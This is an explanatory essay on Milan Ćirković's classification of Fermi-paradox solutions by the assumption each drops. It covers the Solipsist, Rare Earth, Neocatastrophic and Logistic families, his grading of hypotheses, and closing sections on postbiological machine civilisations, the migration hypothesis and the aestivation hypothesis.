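# Ćirković's taxonomy of solutions to Fermi's paradox, and the place of AI in it

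## Fermi's paradox and the assumptions behind the four families

Fermi's paradox, also called the Great Silence, is the conflict between the age and size of our Galaxy, which seem to give other civilisations ample time and space to arise, and the absence of any detected sign of one. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at the Los Alamos laboratory in 1950, and astronomers, biologists, philosophers and novelists have since proposed dozens of answers. Milan Ćirković, a Serbian astronomer who also writes on the philosophy of science, sorts these answers into families by the assumption each one gives up. He set out the scheme in a review article, *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), and extended it in a book, *The Great Silence* (2018).

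The idea behind the scheme applies to paradoxes in general. If reasonable steps lead from reasonable premises to a conclusion that conflicts with what we see, at least one of the steps or premises is false. Listing the assumptions therefore identifies the possible solutions, because each solution rejects at least one of them.

### Two premises and a gap in time

The argument starts from two premises. One is that there are no extraterrestrials in the Solar System. Michael Hart, whose 1975 paper gave the argument its modern form, called this "Fact A". The other is that extraterrestrials have had, other things being equal, more than enough time to get here, either in person or through their probes. (The phrase "other things being equal" does a good deal of work, as the fourth family will show.)

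The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so a ship travelling at one percent of the speed of light would cross it in 10 million years. Ćirković (2020) uses this example to reconstruct Fermi's reasoning in *Velika tišina*, the Serbian edition of the book. For settling the whole Galaxy, the 2009 review gives a range of 1 to 100 million years, which Ćirković takes from Hart and the physicist Frank Tipler. In 1980, Tipler replaced settlers with self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material. Because the copies also make copies, the number of probes grows exponentially, which accounts for the shortest times in the range. The upper end is less certain, since Gray (2015), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, quotes Tipler himself as allowing "less than 300 million years".

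The Earth is 4.46 billion years old, according to the review. Even if settling the Galaxy takes 100 million years, there has been time to do it about 45 times since the Earth formed. At 1 million years, it could have been done more than 4,000 times.

The discrepancy grows when the ages of other planets are considered. In 2001 the astronomer Charles Lineweaver estimated that Earth-like planets began to form in the Galaxy more than 9 billion years ago and that their median age is 6.4 ± 0.7 billion years, which is 1.9 ± 0.7 billion years more than Earth's. By his estimate, half of all Earth-like planets had a head start on us of about 1.9 billion years or more, which is 19 times the slowest settlement time in the review.

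The 2009 figure for the Earth's age is still about right. It dates the Earth from when it had roughly its present mass, while Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses 4.54 ± 0.05 billion years. Using Kipping's figure instead would change the gap by less than 0.1 billion years. The median age of the other planets is less certain. In the book, Ćirković gives the gap as 1.7 ± 0.7 billion years and adds in a footnote that later studies found a larger one, but both of his figures follow Lineweaver's work. The astronomer Jason Wright (2018), in *Milan M. Ćirković*, a review of the book, complains that it presents Lineweaver's ideas without much qualification about how widely the field accepts them. As separate evidence that rocky planets formed early, Kipping cites Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old with five planets smaller than the Earth, although one system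 cannot establish the median age.

Still, the argument tolerates a lot of error here. Subtracting the full margin of error from the smaller gap leaves a billion years, ten times the slowest settlement time in the review's range. The median also matters less than it seems to, since a single early civilisation that spread would make the silence puzzling.

### The five added assumptions

Old planets and an empty Solar System are compatible if, for example, the old planets are barren. The paradox requires further assumptions, and Ćirković lists five.

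*Realism*, which Ćirković calls "naive realism", is the assumption that the world is roughly as we observe it. In Fermi's paradox, it means that our observations are right and that no extraterrestrials are present or visible.

*Naturalism* is the assumption that life and intelligence arose from natural causes, so the chemistry and evolution that produced them on Earth can also produce them elsewhere.

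*Copernicanism* is the assumption that the Earth and its observers are typical of their kind. The right comparison is with other planets like ours, not with random points in the universe, since a random point would almost certainly lie in the empty space between galaxies.

*Gradualism* is the assumption that the slow processes we see today also governed the past and will govern the future. It comes from nineteenth-century geology, above all from Charles Lyell. Applied to the Galaxy, it implies that a living planet with a two-billion-year head start should now be about two billion years further along.

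*Non-exclusivity* is a preference for explanations with few independent causes over explanations that need every civilisation to behave alike. Nuclear war could explain the silence only if every old civilisation had destroyed itself that way, each for its own local reasons. A gamma-ray burst, a brief and extremely energetic cosmic explosion, could cause extinctions over a large part of the Galaxy at once. Ćirković therefore counts the burst as the better kind of explanation, whatever its other merits.

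Unlike the other four, this last item is a rule for choosing between solutions, and breaking it is not enough to solve the paradox. The other four together produce the contradiction. Given naturalism and Copernicanism, a great many planets should have produced intelligent life. Given gradualism, intelligent life on the older planets should have appeared long ago and kept developing since. Given realism, we would know if these civilisations were here. Ćirković concludes that this combined picture must be wrong, because it implies millions of planets with civilisations billions of years old.

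### Giving up one assumption at a time

The Solipsist family drops realism and keeps the other assumptions. On this view, the old civilisations exist, as the argument predicts, but our observations are mistaken. One example is the planetarium hypothesis, which the novelist Stephen Baxter proposed in 2000. He suggested that the sky we observe is an illusion maintained by an advanced civilisation. This would remove the paradox, because an empty sky would no longer be evidence of anything, but the hypothesis is very hard to test. Ćirković includes such ideas mostly for logical completeness, though he does not think them all equally improbable.

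The Rare Earth family keeps realism but drops Copernicanism. On this view, the silence is real, and the reason is that the Earth is unusual. The age gap then poses no problem, because a planet's age makes no difference if nothing complex ever evolves there. The family is named after the book *Rare Earth* (2000) by Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee, who held that microbes are probably common but that complex life needs an exceptionally unlikely combination of conditions. These include a large moon to steady the planet's axis, enough radioactive elements in its interior to drive plate tectonics, and a giant planet at the right distance to deflect comets. Each condition can be challenged separately. For example, Jonathan Horner and Barrie Jones found in simulations that a planet like Jupiter often increases the number of impacts on the inner planets, which counts against the claim that Jupiter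 protects the Earth.

The last family, the Neocatastrophic solutions, keeps Copernicanism but drops gradualism. The silence is real and the Earth is an ordinary planet, but we can't infer from a planet's age how far life on it has developed, because sudden events can stop, reset or transform a civilisation. James Annis proposed in 1999 that gamma-ray bursts have repeatedly reset the development of life over much of the Galaxy. On this view, the 1.9-billion-year head start is irrelevant because life has had only the time since the last reset to develop, and that may be too short for anyone to have reached us.

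Ćirković thinks gradualism is by far the easiest assumption to give up. Geologists have already abandoned the strict version, particularly since 1980, when Luis Alvarez and his colleagues traced the extinction of the dinosaurs to an impact from space. But he acknowledges that if the resets have only recently become rare enough for civilisations to mature, then we live in a special epoch of the Galaxy's history. That is in tension with Copernicanism, which in his broader statement covers our position in time as well as in space. A defender can reply that most observers in such a Galaxy would find themselves in the same epoch, so we are typical observers even though the epoch is unusual. The reply seems fair, but it shows that the assumptions are less independent than they appear in the scheme.

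Naturalism could logically be dropped too. If a supernatural cause can decide where life appears, any distribution of life can be explained, including life on only one planet. Ćirković keeps naturalism because, as he explains in a footnote, he wants to find out how far the paradox remains unresolved on scientific terms. He also relies on the historian of science Iris Fry's "continuity thesis", which holds that no unbridgeable gap separates inorganic matter from life and that life is highly probable under suitable conditions. Fry argues that the scientific study of life's origin presupposes this thesis.

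Ćirković then uses this point against extreme forms of Rare Earth. Someone might put the chance of life arising, even on a favourable planet, at 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> and still insist that it arose naturally here. But nobody can be so confident of naturalism that their chance of being wrong about it is smaller than that, so by this person's own estimate creation is the better explanation. The argument does not apply to Ward and Brownlee, at least for microbes, because they think simple life is common. It also does not rule out the reply that in a large enough universe even an event this rare happens somewhere, and that only there will anyone be around to ask about it.

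### How three families became four

The 2009 review has three families of solutions, followed by a short section titled "Other Solutions" for ideas that Ćirković could not fit into any of them. Geoffrey Landis had shown that waves of settlement can leave large empty bubbles behind, and we might live in one. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum had argued that rapid expansion is unsustainable, so civilisations stay compact. Ćirković himself, with Robert Bradbury, had suggested that advanced societies (probably machine ones) move to the cold outer edge of the Galaxy, where they can process information most efficiently.

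These ideas all involve a limit on what civilisations can do or on what is worth their while. *The Great Silence* (2018) gives such limits their own chapter and name, the Logistic family. CERN Courier's review of the book describes this family as the most heterogeneous of the four and traces it to possible universal physical, economic or metabolic limits.

The Logistic family, unlike the other three, does not require dropping any of the listed assumptions. Ćirković writes in the preface to his book that giving up the postulates one at a time produces all four families. The CERN Courier reviewer repeats this when describing the core chapters, but pairs only three of the families with an assumption. The fourth pairing is hard to find because a Logistic solution can work with every assumption in place. If travel between the stars took too many resources for any civilization, the sky would still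 be silent even if our observations were correct, the Earth was typical, no catastrophe had intervened, and nothing supernatural was going on.

The clause "other things being equal" in the premise about time has failed, since civilisations could have had time to come here without doing so. The argument needs a further assumption, not among the five, that civilisations with enough time will spread or at least make themselves conspicuous. Adding it would restore the symmetry of the preface. Ćirković comes close to doing so in 2009, when he rejects the cliché that life fills every available niche and says that interstellar expansion should not be the default hypothesis. Without that addition, the Logistic family covers limits on behaviour and means, while each of the other three is defined by denying a principle.

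Wright also objects that Ćirković asserts two premises in his book without justification. The first is that some ancient species would by now dominate the Galaxy's energy budget, and the second is that we could hardly have failed to notice. Denying the first, perhaps because nobody finds it practical to enclose whole stars in energy collectors, gives a Logistic solution. Denying the second gives the view that Wright thinks many people in the field hold, that the Galaxy is not silent and we have barely begun to listen. Taken literally, the taxonomy makes this a Solipsist solution because it faults our observations, which puts it oddly alongside the planetarium hypothesis.

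Another way to divide the answers is by when the obstacle occurs. The economist Robin Hanson uses the term *Great Filter* for whatever makes dead matter so unlikely to give rise to a visible, expanding civilisation. It may lie behind us, for instance if life hardly ever begins, or ahead of us, if civilisations at our stage hardly ever get much further.

### Is it Fermi's, and is it a paradox?

Gray answers no to both questions. Fermi published nothing on the subject. In the 1980s Eric Jones wrote to the three surviving guests from the 1950 lunch, and one of them, Herbert York, recalled Fermi concluding that interstellar flight might be impossible, or not worth the effort, or that civilisations might not last long enough to manage it. None of the three remembered him doubting that extraterrestrials exist. The inference from "they are not here" to "they do not exist" is Hart's, and the phrase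 "Fermi's paradox" first appeared in print in 1977. Gray thinks that attaching Fermi's name to the argument did harm. In 1981 Senator William Proxmire used Tipler's version of it when he cut off funding for NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI).

Gray points out that a paradox derives a contradiction from premises we have reason to accept, whereas Hart's argument needs several that nobody knows to be true: that interstellar travel is feasible, that the Galaxy would fill up quickly, that the Earth would be among the settled worlds, and that the settlement would then last for many millions of years. The lack of detected radio signals does not establish absence either, because the surveys Gray cites had covered much of the sky in only 0.3 gigahertz of the usable window from 1 to 10 gigahertz.

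Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, replies that a problem's name has no bearing on its importance. Astronomers study planetary nebulae, even though these have nothing to do with planets. More substantially, he restates the problem so that it no longer depends on travel. We detect no activity or trace of other civilisations anywhere from which light has had time to reach us. This Great Silence conflicts with the existence of many such civilisations and with conventional assumptions about their capacities. He grants that it need not be a paradox in the logician's sense, but the same was true of a problem well worth studying, Olbers' paradox, which asks why the night sky is dark if stars fill the universe.

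Ćirković is surely right about the name, though Gray's point has caught on. The astrophysicist Duncan Forgan titled a section of his book on the subject "Fermi's Paradox Is Not His, and It Isn't a Paradox". The two disagree less about the logic than their tone suggests, since the premises Gray doubts are the kind that Ćirković's taxonomy is meant to list. But the wider version of the paradox replaces the assumption of starships with the assumption that ancient civilisations would be visible from here, which makes Gray's complaint about incomplete searches a stronger objection than it was to the narrower version.

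### A sharper statement

Kipping, by contrast, keeps the emphasis on travel and extends it from the Galaxy to the universe. He supposes that galaxies occasionally give rise to a self-spreading technology that expands in all directions and leaves no room for observers like us. He calls this an "infection", whether it consists of probes or of something nobody has thought of. The three parameters of his model are the rate λ at which a galaxy produces infections, the speed at which they spread, and the earliest date at which they can begin.

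A galaxy remains untouched only if it has produced no infection itself and none has arrived from outside. For independent random events, the chance of having had none is e<sup>−X</sup>, where X is the number one would expect. Here X is proportional to λ, so the fraction of galaxies already infected is

f = 1 − e<sup>−kλ</sup>

where k depends on the speed, the starting date and the expansion of the universe. Speed matters a great deal, because the volume from which an infection could have reached us grows with the cube of it.

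If infections spread at a tenth of the speed of light, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half of the universe would be infected by now if one galaxy in a million had ever produced an infection. With a later start, at 7.3 billion years, the figure is one in 240,000. Near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. The transition is also abrupt. By the formula, a tenfold increase in λ raises the infected share from half to 99.9 percent. Kipping told Universe Today, an astronomy news site, that the resulting limit is "by far the strongest statistical statement we can make in all of SETI".

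The calculation holds up, given its premises, but it is much less clear what one may infer from it, as Kipping himself recognises. Even a universe that is 99.9 percent full contains empty pockets, and observers like us could only find themselves in one. If our existence is the only evidence, it may therefore tell us very little about f. Another approach gives extra weight to hypotheses on which there are more observers, and the favoured value of f is then about 63 percent. At that value, infections are frequent enough to go with many civilisations but rare enough to leave them somewhere to live. There is no agreed theory of how to reason in these cases.

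The model still relies on Ćirković's assumptions. Using the same λ for every galaxy is a form of Copernicanism, and holding it constant over time is a form of gradualism. Even if we accept that λ is tiny, we cannot use the model to tell which family is right. It counts only the infections that somebody starts, so λ is zero both in a universe without other civilisations and in one full of civilisations that stay at home.

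## How the solutions are sorted and graded

*The Great Silence* covers 36 hypotheses: 13 Solipsist, 5 Rare Earth, 10 Neocatastrophic and 8 Logistic. Ćirković gives most of them playful names, such as "Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb" for nuclear self-destruction. The table shows three from each family. Its last two columns follow *What is Paradoxical About 'Fermi's Paradox'?* (Hepçağlayan, Watkins and Powell, 2020), which reviews the book and lists the principles that each hypothesis breaks.

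| Family | Hypothesis | Why we see nobody | Assumption dropped | Breaks non-exclusivity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solipsist | Zoo | Advanced civilisations keep away from us on purpose | Realism | Yes |
| Solipsist | Directed Panspermia | Someone seeded the Earth with life, so we are the extraterrestrials | Realism | No |
| Solipsist | New Cosmogony | Very old civilisations have merged with what we take for laws of physics | Realism | No |
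| Rare Earth | Early Great Filter | An early step towards intelligence hardly ever happens | Copernicanism | No |
| Rare Earth | Gaian Window | Few living planets keep a stable climate | Copernicanism | No |
| Rare Earth | Permanence | Intelligence evolves and then fades away | Copernicanism | No |
| Neocatastrophic | Astrobiological Phase Transition | Galaxy-wide disasters kept resetting life until recently | Gradualism | No |
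| Neocatastrophic | Stop Worrying and Love the Bomb | Civilisations destroy themselves in nuclear wars | Gradualism | Yes |
| Neocatastrophic | Introvert Big Brother | Civilisations end up under permanent totalitarian rule | Gradualism | Yes |
| Logistic | Persistence | Settlement leaves large gaps, and we live in one | None | Yes |
| Logistic | Sustainability | Fast expansion is unsustainable | None | Yes |
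| Logistic | Galactic Stomach Ache | A life without stress ruins civilisations | None | Yes |

In the full list, 21 of the 36 hypotheses break non-exclusivity: six Solipsist, seven Neocatastrophic and all eight Logistic. The Logistic family therefore does break a principle, but 13 hypotheses in other families break the same one. A 2018 Goodreads review instead describes the family as rejecting "economic" assumptions about what advanced civilisations can do. That description is closer to the assumption missing from the 2009 scheme, that civilisations with enough time will spread or become conspicuous.

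### The grades

Ćirković also grades each hypothesis from A to F. According to CERN Courier, the grades reflect how fully each hypothesis would solve the paradox, not how likely it is to be true. In a 2019 review for the *Journal of Scientific Exploration*, the novelist Damien Broderick calls the grades "rather subjective" and counts nine Fs and a single A minus, for the Gaian Window. A Goodreads reviewer says half of the hypotheses get a D or an F. The second-best grade is a B plus, for Deadly Probes, in which self-replicating machines destroy intelligent life.

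The Gaian Window goes back to a 2016 proposal by Aditya Chopra and Charles Lineweaver, the astronomer whose planet ages sharpen the paradox. They suggested that life may start easily on wet, rocky planets but seldom lasts, because a young planet's climate is unstable. If the planet warms a little, more water evaporates, and the vapour traps more heat. If it cools a little, ice spreads and reflects more sunlight. Either change can reinforce itself until the surface is too hot or too cold for life. The planet stays habitable only if its microbes spread quickly enough to begin regulating the atmosphere, and on most planets they don't. Centauri Dreams' *A New Filter for Life's Survival* (2016) discussed the idea as a possible filter that keeps the Galaxy's population low.

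The Gaian Window hypothesis does well because it is compatible with two of the findings that, according to Ćirković's 2009 review, have made the paradox worse: the rapid appearance of life on the early Earth and the toughness of microbes in extreme environments. It also avoids his argument against people who treat the origin of life as astronomically improbable, because it places the difficulty later. A Serbian reader on Goodreads notes an objection based on René Heller and John Armstrong's idea of "superhabitable" planets. If some planets suit life better than the Earth does, the window may not be so narrow.

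### The best grade and the cheapest assumption

The Gaian Window's A minus is surprising, since that solution gives up Copernicanism, and Ćirković concluded in 2009 that gradualism was by far the easiest assumption to give up. He does not seem to have changed his mind. In the preface to the book, he says he disagrees entirely with the "rare Earth" theorists who see no plausible targets for SETI in the Galaxy. Wright even reads the book as holding that Rare Earth solutions have lost nearly all credibility. According to the Goodreads review that lists the grades, Ćirković also names five personal favourites, of which three are Neocatastrophic, one is Solipsist and one is Logistic.

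The two verdicts differ in scope, since in 2009 Ćirković was comparing how much is lost by giving up whole principles, whereas the grades are for single hypotheses. A weak family can still contain a good hypothesis. The Gaian Window is also a mild case because it allows life to survive on a few planets. Someone who expects other civilisations in the Galaxy can therefore accept it.

Ćirković later became more cautious about gradualism. In *Close Encounters of the Philosophical Kind* (2016), he says that the question is too complex to settle yet and that he is not assuming gradualism will turn out to be false. One difficulty is that "gradual" depends on the timescale. Earthquakes can be disastrous, but they are frequent and local enough for geologists to treat them as part of the Earth's normal behaviour. The inhabitants of a planet where quakes were always violent and came less than once a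 century might class them as catastrophes. Similarly, a disaster that resets the Galaxy every few hundred million years is a regular process over billions of years, even though it is a catastrophe for its victims.

### One cause or a million

Non-exclusivity comes from the astrophysicist and novelist David Brin, who wrote in 1983 that "diversity will tend to prevail unless there exists a mechanism to enforce conformity". Suppose, for example, that 1,000 civilisations have arisen in the Galaxy and that each has a 99 percent chance of destroying itself in a nuclear war. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. On average ten would survive, and one that spread would be enough to end the silence. For a 50 percent chance that all of a million civilisations destroy themselves, each one's chance of survival would have to be about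 1 in 1.4 million, and it is hard to believe that nuclear war is so reliably fatal.

A gamma-ray burst avoids this multiplication because it hits many planets at once. In the phase-transition hypothesis, which Ćirković developed from James Annis's idea of repeated resets, the bursts become rarer as the Galaxy ages. Once the usual gap between bursts exceeds the time life needs to produce a civilisation, many planets produce one at about the same time. The Galaxy then goes from nearly dead to full of intelligent life within roughly 1 to 100 million years, and we live during the change. If so, most other civilisations are about as old as ours, which makes searching for them more worthwhile.

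But Ćirković grants that a common cause could miss some old habitable regions by chance, and the original problem returns for each of them. Life might also adapt to high radiation. The hypothesis still needs far less luck than universal nuclear war, though how much less depends on how much of the Galaxy the bursts cover.

Ćirković distinguishes non-exclusivity from Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, with an example he invented and considers far-fetched. In it, the first civilisation in the Galaxy quarantines every later one. This explanation is more complicated than nuclear war, but it does better on non-exclusivity because one cause explains everything. He accepts that the quarantine explanation may be less probable on other grounds, and that non-exclusivity itself may be false. He uses non-exclusivity together with the other principles to sort hypotheses.

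Whether a hypothesis breaks non-exclusivity can depend on its details. Hepçağlayan and colleagues mark the Zoo hypothesis as breaking it, as Ćirković did in 2009, because many independent civilisations would have to keep to one policy. An almost identical version, in which a single civilisation enforces the policy, passes. The Gaian Window raises a similar question because it needs life to fail separately on a great many planets. Its best defence is probably that the same physics and chemistry operate on all of them, which is a mechanism for conformity in Brin's sense. Nothing comparable makes the politics of different civilisations alike. If so, non-exclusivity depends less on the number of separate causes than on how similar the circumstances are.

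### Permanence, a hard case

One hypothesis doesn't fit well into any of the families. It comes from Karl Schroeder's 2002 novel *Permanence*, and Ćirković examined it as a serious proposal in a 2005 essay of the same title. It assumes that natural selection keeps a trait only while it is useful. Intelligence is useful for dealing with unfamiliar problems. A species that has fully mastered its surroundings can live by instinct, and it may then lose its intelligence as cave fish lose their eyes.

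Schroeder's characters explain this with crocodiles. Humans could live in a swamp if they had the right machines or kept it drained. Over thousands or millions of years, though, a war or breakdown would interrupt the society that maintained the machines, and the crocodiles would take over again because they only need to swim and eat. On a larger scale, a civilisation settles many planets, the settlements drift apart, and on each planet descendants who need no tools eventually replace the toolmakers. This decline is slower than the rise, and a species doesn't escape it by evolving quickly, since its decline also starts sooner.

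Ćirković objects that a civilisation that foresaw the danger could build layers of safeguards, each taking over when the last fails, and that there is no clear reason why it could not keep adding layers. Much the same objection applies to nuclear war, because a single success would be enough. In 2009 he added that the engineering works of such civilisations should still be visible after their builders could no longer use them.

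Ćirković files Schroeder's Permanence under Rare Earth, and in 2009 he suggested calling it the "rare mind" hypothesis. The label is odd, because civilisations do arise in Schroeder's galaxy, and some are starfaring for millions of years. In his own essay, Ćirković writes that Schroeder departs radically from the rare-Earth view and in effect argues against it. Schroeder's picture could even pass for an extreme Copernicanism, in which intelligence matters no more to the universe than the blue of a butterfly's wings.

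The filing can be defended on the ground that if intelligence never lasts, few planets have it at any one time, and ours is one of the few. But Copernicanism is about how we compare with other observers, and on this hypothesis we are quite ordinary ones, living in the short phase when a species has a civilisation. Permanence conflicts instead with the expectation that a civilisation with a long head start keeps advancing. Ćirković treats that expectation as part of gradualism, but the Neocatastrophic family is for sudden events, and this decline is slow. In the 2009 review, he mentions "belief in unlimited progress" as a source of the paradox but doesn't list it among the assumptions. If he had, Permanence would belong to the family of solutions that reject it.

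### Can any solution meet all the standards?

Hepçağlayan, Watkins and Powell argue that no plausible solution can satisfy all of Ćirković's standards, and that the standards therefore need revision. Every hypothesis on their list violates at least one standard, which supports their argument.

This largely follows from how the scheme works. Anyone who expects civilisations to spread or become visible has to give up realism, naturalism, Copernicanism or gradualism. Ćirković then judges the solutions by the same principles, so giving one up counts against a solution. A solution can keep all four only by giving a reason, applicable to every civilisation, why civilisations don't spread or become visible. A law of physics that ruled out both interstellar travel and visible engineering would be such a reason. But Ćirković sees no reason to think interstellar travel impossible, and none of the eight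 Logistic hypotheses relies on so strict a limit.

Ćirković admitted in 2009 that nobody had found a solution meeting all the standards "thus far", which suggests that one might still be found. By 2016 he asked strong candidates to meet "all—or most" of them. The weaker requirement is the sensible one because it treats violations of the standards as drawbacks to compare, as his 2009 verdict on gradualism already did.

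He is also open to combining solutions. In 2009 he suggested that totalitarian civilisations might release deadly probes, and according to CERN Courier, his book also describes civilisations that stay quiet because such probes are present. Discussing mass extinctions in the essay on Permanence, he guesses that the true solution will balance catastrophic and gradual effects.

Combining hypotheses can greatly reduce how much each one has to assume. Suppose that life begins on a million planets and the Gaian Window lets only 100 of them produce a civilisation. If each civilisation then has a 99 percent chance of destroying itself, the chance that none survives is 37 percent. Without the Gaian Window, there would be a million civilisations with the same odds, and practically no chance that all of them would destroy themselves. Yet the combination breaks Copernicanism, gradualism and non-exclusivity,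 so it looks worse than either part if one only counts the principles broken, which doesn't measure how badly a solution breaks each one.

The hypotheses combined in a solution must also be compatible. For instance, the Zoo hypothesis requires other civilisations, so it cannot be combined with an Early Great Filter strict enough to make ours the only one. *Formalizing the Fermi paradox and combining consistent explanatory hypotheses* uses propositional logic to examine such combinations. It concludes that every proposal so far explains why we fail to detect extraterrestrials but does not solve the paradox.

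### What the families add to a list

The physicist Stephen Webb collected 50 solutions in his popular book *Where Is Everybody?* (2002), and 75 in the 2015 edition. He groups them by outcome: extraterrestrials are or were here, they exist but we have not yet seen or heard from them, or they do not exist. Ćirković praises the book as an introduction but thinks its taxonomy could be much better. He argues that a long list hides the fact that many entries are versions of the same idea. He grants that his own scheme is one of many possible, and compares a good classification to a map, which is valuable to an explorer because it shows the blank areas.

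Sorting solutions by assumption, unlike sorting them by outcome, shows what somebody must give up to accept each one. It also helps researchers decide what to look for. As Ćirković pointed out in 2009, Rare Earth solutions remove most of the reason to search for signals, while most Neocatastrophic ones suggest that there are civilisations of about our own age to find.

This works only if the same evidence supports or weakens every solution in a family, which is not the case for the Rare Earth family. Finding complex life on several nearby planets would be strong evidence against the Gaian Window. It would not affect Permanence, which concerns what happens after intelligence has evolved, or Thoughtfood Exhaustion, another member of the family, in which minds decay once they have nothing left to learn.

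## Postbiological intelligence as a reason for silence

The historian of science Steven Dick argues in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003) that most intelligence in the universe is likely to be *postbiological*, meaning that it runs on machines, whether it was built as artificial intelligence (AI) or copied from living minds. In most discussions of Fermi's paradox, other civilisations are societies of living creatures with biological motives, but Dick thinks this is probably wrong for any civilisation much older than ours. Ćirković uses Dick's idea to explain the silence, because machines may have no reason to spread.

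Dick estimates that intelligence could have appeared in our Galaxy four to five billion years ago. Culture changes much faster than biology evolves, and a civilisation that has invented computers may need only a few centuries to build minds better than its own. Dick thinks it is almost certain to do so within 1,000 years. If civilisations then last a billion years, the biological stage takes up a millionth of their history, so only about one civilisation in a million is biological at any given time.

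He attributes this change to what he calls the *Intelligence Principle*, which holds that cultures evolve mainly through efforts to preserve and increase their knowledge and intelligence, and that a society will raise its intelligence whenever it can. He argues that intelligence helps societies survive competition, so one that declines to increase it puts itself at risk. Dick admits that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution, so the principle is an extrapolation from human history. The one-in-a-million figure also depends on civilisations surviving for a billion years, and we don't know that any has.

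### The empire-state and the city-state

In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) argues that people who expect a postbiological future are inconsistent, because they explain human ambitions by natural selection yet expect machines to pursue the same ambitions by better means. Living things spread into every available niche because the ones that did so left more descendants. A mind running on a computer has no genes to pass on and can easily copy itself whenever it likes. Ćirković concludes that the drive to expand should fade once minds are no longer products of natural selection.

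Ćirković compares two simplified models of an *advanced technological civilisation*, his term for a society that can manipulate matter and energy on a large scale and is safe from natural hazards. The "empire-state" spreads from star to star and keeps using more resources. The "city-state" stays in its home system, perhaps fetching material from a few neighbouring ones, and concentrates on using what it has more efficiently. It still watches the rest of the Galaxy through telescopes and tiny probes.

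Some of Ćirković's arguments for the city-state don't depend on motives. Fusion in a star turns less than 1 percent of its mass into energy, and he estimates that the gravitational field of a dead star holds at least ten times as much usable energy. An efficient civilisation could therefore live off its own system long after its star had burned out. Signals also take years to travel between stars, so a society spread over many of them would find it hard to think or act as one. Expansion also means war if other civilisations already occupy some of the targets.

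City-states would also be hard to see. Street lamps waste energy by lighting up the night sky, and this waste makes the Earth look inhabited from a distance. Ćirković thinks a civilisation that used every photon would be nearly invisible. This goes too far, since any energy a civilisation uses must eventually leave as heat. Efficiency would let a city-state do more with the same energy, but if it used its star's whole output, it would still glow in the infrared.

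Ćirković also argues from history, which he says has produced countless city-states but no more than two dozen empires. He rightly calls this his weakest argument, since a single empire would end the silence.

### Moving to the cold

In *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), Ćirković and Bradbury ask where an efficient machine civilisation would live. Their answer, the migration hypothesis, appears in *The Great Silence* as Living on the Rim, one of the Logistic solutions.

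The hypothesis is based on a physical limit. With an amount of energy E, a computer at temperature T can process at most

I<sub>max</sub> = E / (kT ln 2)

bits of information. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and ln 2 is about 0.69. If E is in ergs (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule) and T is in kelvins, or degrees above absolute zero, this works out at 1.05 × 10<sup>16</sup> × E / T. Colder computers can therefore do more with the same energy.

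| Temperature | Where | Most bits per erg |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K | A warm room on Earth | 3.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> |
| 10 K | Inside a giant cloud of interstellar gas | 1.05 × 10<sup>15</sup> |
| 2.7 K | Empty space far from any galaxy | 3.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

An erg of energy supports 30 times as much computation at 10 K as in a warm room, and about 110 times as much at 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background. Nothing can get colder than this faint radiation left over from the Big Bang without spending energy on refrigeration. Gas clouds are cold, but they are a poor place to compute because they break up within about a million years and massive stars form inside them.

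The alternative is to move to the edge of the Galaxy, where there is less starlight to heat things. Far enough out, nearly all the stars lie closer to the centre, so the Galaxy acts roughly as a point source of light. The light that reaches an object then falls with the square of its distance R from the centre, while the heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature T. When the two balance, T is proportional to 1/√R, so the number of bits per erg grows only as √R. Moving four times as far out doubles it, and even this holds only until the microwave background becomes the main source of heat. The migrants finally stop because matter also runs out.

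Temperature gives machines a strong reason to leave warm planets but a much weaker one to go to the galaxy's rim. Ćirković and Bradbury put the energy density near the Sun at 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup> ergs per cubic centimetre for starlight and 4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> for the microwave background. Together they would keep a perfectly black object far from any star at about 3.5 K. Cooling it to 2.7 K would raise its efficiency by less than 30 percent. An object that radiates poorly, as interstellar dust does, would be warmer and so would gain more from cooling. Ćirković and Bradbury roughly estimate that efficiency rises considerably at distances beyond about 33,000 light-years from the galactic centre. They also give other reasons to move outward, such as fewer exploding stars and gas that still has most of its nuclear fuel.

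Ćirković and Bradbury call the last of the hypothesis's eight assumptions the most controversial. It is that all advanced civilisations will tend to maximise the efficiency of their information processing, whatever their biology or culture. They argue that a civilisation will end up pursuing either pleasure or achievement, and will want the greatest possible computing capacity in either case. This explains why a civilisation would want a lot of computing, but not why it would stay small. In the formula, computing capacity rises with energy and falls with temperature, so a civilisation that wants more computing can look for more energy instead of somewhere colder. Taking over a second star like its own would double its energy supply, which is far more than our black object would gain by moving to the rim.

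The same assumption makes non-exclusivity hard to satisfy, since it needs every civilisation to behave alike. Ćirković and Bradbury nevertheless think their solution satisfies it well, because a hundred civilisations destroying themselves in unrelated wars would require a hundred separate causes, whereas the migration hypothesis needs only its eight assumptions. But civilisations may have different values, even though thermodynamics is the same everywhere. If a hundred civilisations decide independently, each must be 99.3 percent likely to stay compact for there to be an even chance that they all do. Ćirković mentions in *Against the Empire* that city-states might contain any neighbour that tried to build an empire. That would supply a common cause, but it would require somebody to police the Galaxy.

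The hypothesis is testable. Ćirković and Bradbury predict that radio searches of nearby stars will find nothing, but an empty Galaxy would give the same result. A better test is to look for heat from large engineering works at the edges of nearby spiral galaxies.

### Waiting for the cold

A civilisation could also stay where it is and wait for the universe to cool. *The Great Silence* calls this solution "Great Old Ones", after the sleeping gods in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and classes it as a Logistic solution. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) develops the idea as the *aestivation hypothesis*, after the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

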